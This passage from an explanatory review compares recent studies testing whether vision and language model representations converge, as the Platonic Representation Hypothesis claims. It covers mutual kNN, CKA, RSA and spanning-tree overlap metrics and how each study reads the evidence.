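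A negative R² shows that the old line doesn't extend to newer models, but it doesn't by itself show that alignment has stopped rising, because a curve that keeps rising more slowly would also produce a negative R². On three of the benchmarks, the line fit even the original models poorly. The test also used only four vision models, all DINOv2, which may cap the score. Language models can get much better at arithmetic without learning more about what pictures show, so a flat line on GSM8K is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a flat line on Wikitext would be. The newer models had at most about 70 billion parameters, and the test doesn't show what happens when vision and language models improve together.

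### What the two modalities have in common

Koepke and colleagues then looked at which parts of the representations agree. They used ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions of up to about 1,000 words. They measured the similarity between models of the same modality as a reference, which they call a ceiling.

The ceiling helps answer a question Huh and colleagues left open, whether 0.16 is a high or a low score. With one image per class, pairs of vision models had mutual kNN scores between 0.48 and 0.68, similar to their scores on the Wikipedia images. Even models given the same images therefore score well below 1, but their scores are about three to four times as high as that of the best pairing of a vision and a language model.

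The apparent size of the gap depends on the metric. Calibrated similarity between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision ceiling with CKA but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA, which here compares the rank order of all distances. The main reason is that CKA mostly reflects the largest principal components. The researchers started with only the leading components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA and added the rest step by step. The first three components accounted for about 30 percent of the variance in each model but 80 percent of the weight in CKA.

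| Components kept | RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|
| First 3 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.55 |

Adding the remaining components lowered RSA between vision and language models by 0.20 but CKA by only 0.01. As these components were added, the order of distances in each model kept getting closer to the order in the full model, and RSA between two vision models or two language models fell by at most 0.02. The components therefore carry structure, not just noise, and this structure is consistent within each modality but differs between the two. Vision-language agreement peaked at three components in nearly every test with 12 language models.

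Three components are enough for the best agreement on the overall order of distances, but agreement on neighbors probably needs more, such as the roughly 100 dimensions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*

From these results, Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. One of their own measurements fits this conclusion poorly. When they computed RSA separately within each class, for instance among images of one kind of dog, similarity between the two modalities was 77 to 85 percent of the vision ceiling. When they replaced each class with its average, which leaves only the relations between classes, RSA between the modalities was 0.79, or 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement among vision models, the modalities therefore agreed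 nearly as well on details within a class as on how classes relate. The large shortfall appears only when a single ranking includes both kinds of distance, so the modalities may differ partly in how they weigh differences within a class against differences between classes.

Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence that the remaining gap comes from how the models organize information rather than from information missing from the captions. They point out that language models represent the same captions very similarly at every length. But that similarity doesn't rule out missing information, because even a 1,000-word caption can omit most of what a vision model encodes, such as the exact outline of a dog.

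### Agreement on a spanning tree

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison between local and global metrics because the metrics differ in two ways. Mutual kNN considers only nearby inputs and ignores their distances, whereas CKA considers all inputs and takes distances into account. The calibrated results can't show which difference matters, so the researchers built a metric that considers all inputs but ignores distances.

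The metric uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, go through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the farthest, and link a pair unless earlier links already connect the two inputs. With n inputs, this gives n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common:

tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

In the example with roundness and smoothness, both systems link marble with apple, pinecone with brick, and apple with pinecone. The overlap is therefore 1, although the links have lengths of 1, 4 and 5 in one system and 2, 3 and 5 in the other. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap with n inputs is 2/n, which is 0.5 for four inputs and 0.002 for 1,024.

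On the same 204 model pairs and 1,024 captioned images, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as mutual kNN did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to a structure that spans all the inputs.

Some correlation is expected because the tree and the neighbor lists share many links. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, since that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. Two inputs can be each other's nearest neighbor and share a link, so the n inputs supply at least n/2 such links, which is at least half of the tree's n − 1 links. You et al. acknowledge that the tree's links need not be long and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry.

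They then added distances back in. Each link or neighbor that two networks share gets a weight that depends on how well its length matches, after rescaling each network's distances to a common size:

weight = (shorter length / longer length)^(1/τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If we leave out the rescaling, the three weights in the example are 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at τ = 1, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.75. At τ = 0.1 the score is 0.35. The table shows the average results for the 204 pairs.

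| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Share of the neighbor score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Both scores fell at nearly the same rate, so the strength of agreement here depends on whether the metric counts distances, not on whether it is local or global. The result was similar with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and for 143 pairs of video and language models. Whether the metric was local or global mattered only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 90 percent of the model pairs still agreed on neighbors significantly more than expected by chance, but only 40 percent did so on the tree.

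The fall in score is weak evidence that the two modalities disagree about distances. At τ = 0.01, a 10 percent mismatch removes a link almost completely, so any two networks that are not nearly identical would lose most of their score. The experiments pair language models only with vision or video models, so they don't show how fast the score would fall between two vision models. You and colleagues recognize that a stricter test must lower the score, and they put more weight on how the score changes with capability. For both neighbors and the tree, the score rose less with capability as distances counted for more, and statistical tests within model families confirmed this. More capable models therefore agree better on which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree better on how far apart those inputs are.

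### Comparing the three readings

| | Shared between vision and language | Not shared, or not converging | Largest set of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Which inputs are close neighbors | Overall geometry and the distances between neighbors | 1,024 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Broad categories | The finer arrangement of inputs | 15 million |
| You and colleagues | Which inputs are linked, as neighbors or in the tree | The lengths of the links | 1,024 |

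All three groups reproduce the finding that, on about a thousand captioned images, more capable language models agree better with vision models about which ten inputs, or 1 percent, are closest to a given one. Gröger and colleagues call this agreement local because it concerns only ten neighbors. Koepke and colleagues call the same measurement coarse because the nearest 1 percent of a small and varied collection may be only loosely similar. The calibrated trend is almost as strong with 100 neighbors, a tenth of all the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the neighborhoods being small.

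The readings conflict over closer neighbors. If networks were converging on local neighborhoods in general, better language models should also share more of an input's ten nearest neighbors with vision models when the gallery holds a million inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that they don't. This counts against the Aristotelian hypothesis as worded, but it doesn't undermine the calibrated results behind it. The same doubt applies to the spanning tree, because its links mainly join inputs to their closest neighbors, and those matches disappeared as the gallery grew. None of these studies measured tree overlap on a large gallery, but it would probably fall sharply.

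The disagreement over global structure is partly a matter of wording. Gröger and colleagues found that global similarity doesn't clearly rise with capability. Koepke and colleagues found that it is fairly high on ImageNet with detailed captions, and You and colleagues found that similarity in one kind of global structure, the tree, does rise. All three findings can be true, because the first is about a trend, the second about a level, and the third about a different metric. A CKA score that is high but doesn't rise with capability would mean that vision and language models are alike in their few largest components without becoming more alike.

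RSA with a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, yet its score for vision and language models still falls well short of the vision ceiling. The claim that relations converge while distances don't therefore holds for the closest pairs in a small collection, but not for all relations among the inputs.

Huh and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in their 2024 paper. They wrote that two models cannot converge if their inputs contain different information, and suggested that alignment rises only up to a cap set by the information the inputs share and by the models' capacity. In a first test, they shortened detailed image descriptions to various lengths and found that longer versions aligned better with vision models. They left open whether the cap matters in practice, and Koepke and colleagues argue that it does. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the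 2024 paper's four authors, for discussing their disagreements openly, but they don't report his arguments, so the original authors' side of the debate is mostly in the 2024 paper.

A defender can still reply that even a 1,000-word caption loses information, so these experiments never meet the condition under which the hypothesis predicts full convergence. That protects the hypothesis, but it also means the hypothesis predicts little about models trained on real images and text. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing whether a text description can be complete enough to reconstruct the image from it. If such descriptions exist and strong models still arrange them differently from the images, missing information can no longer explain the gap.
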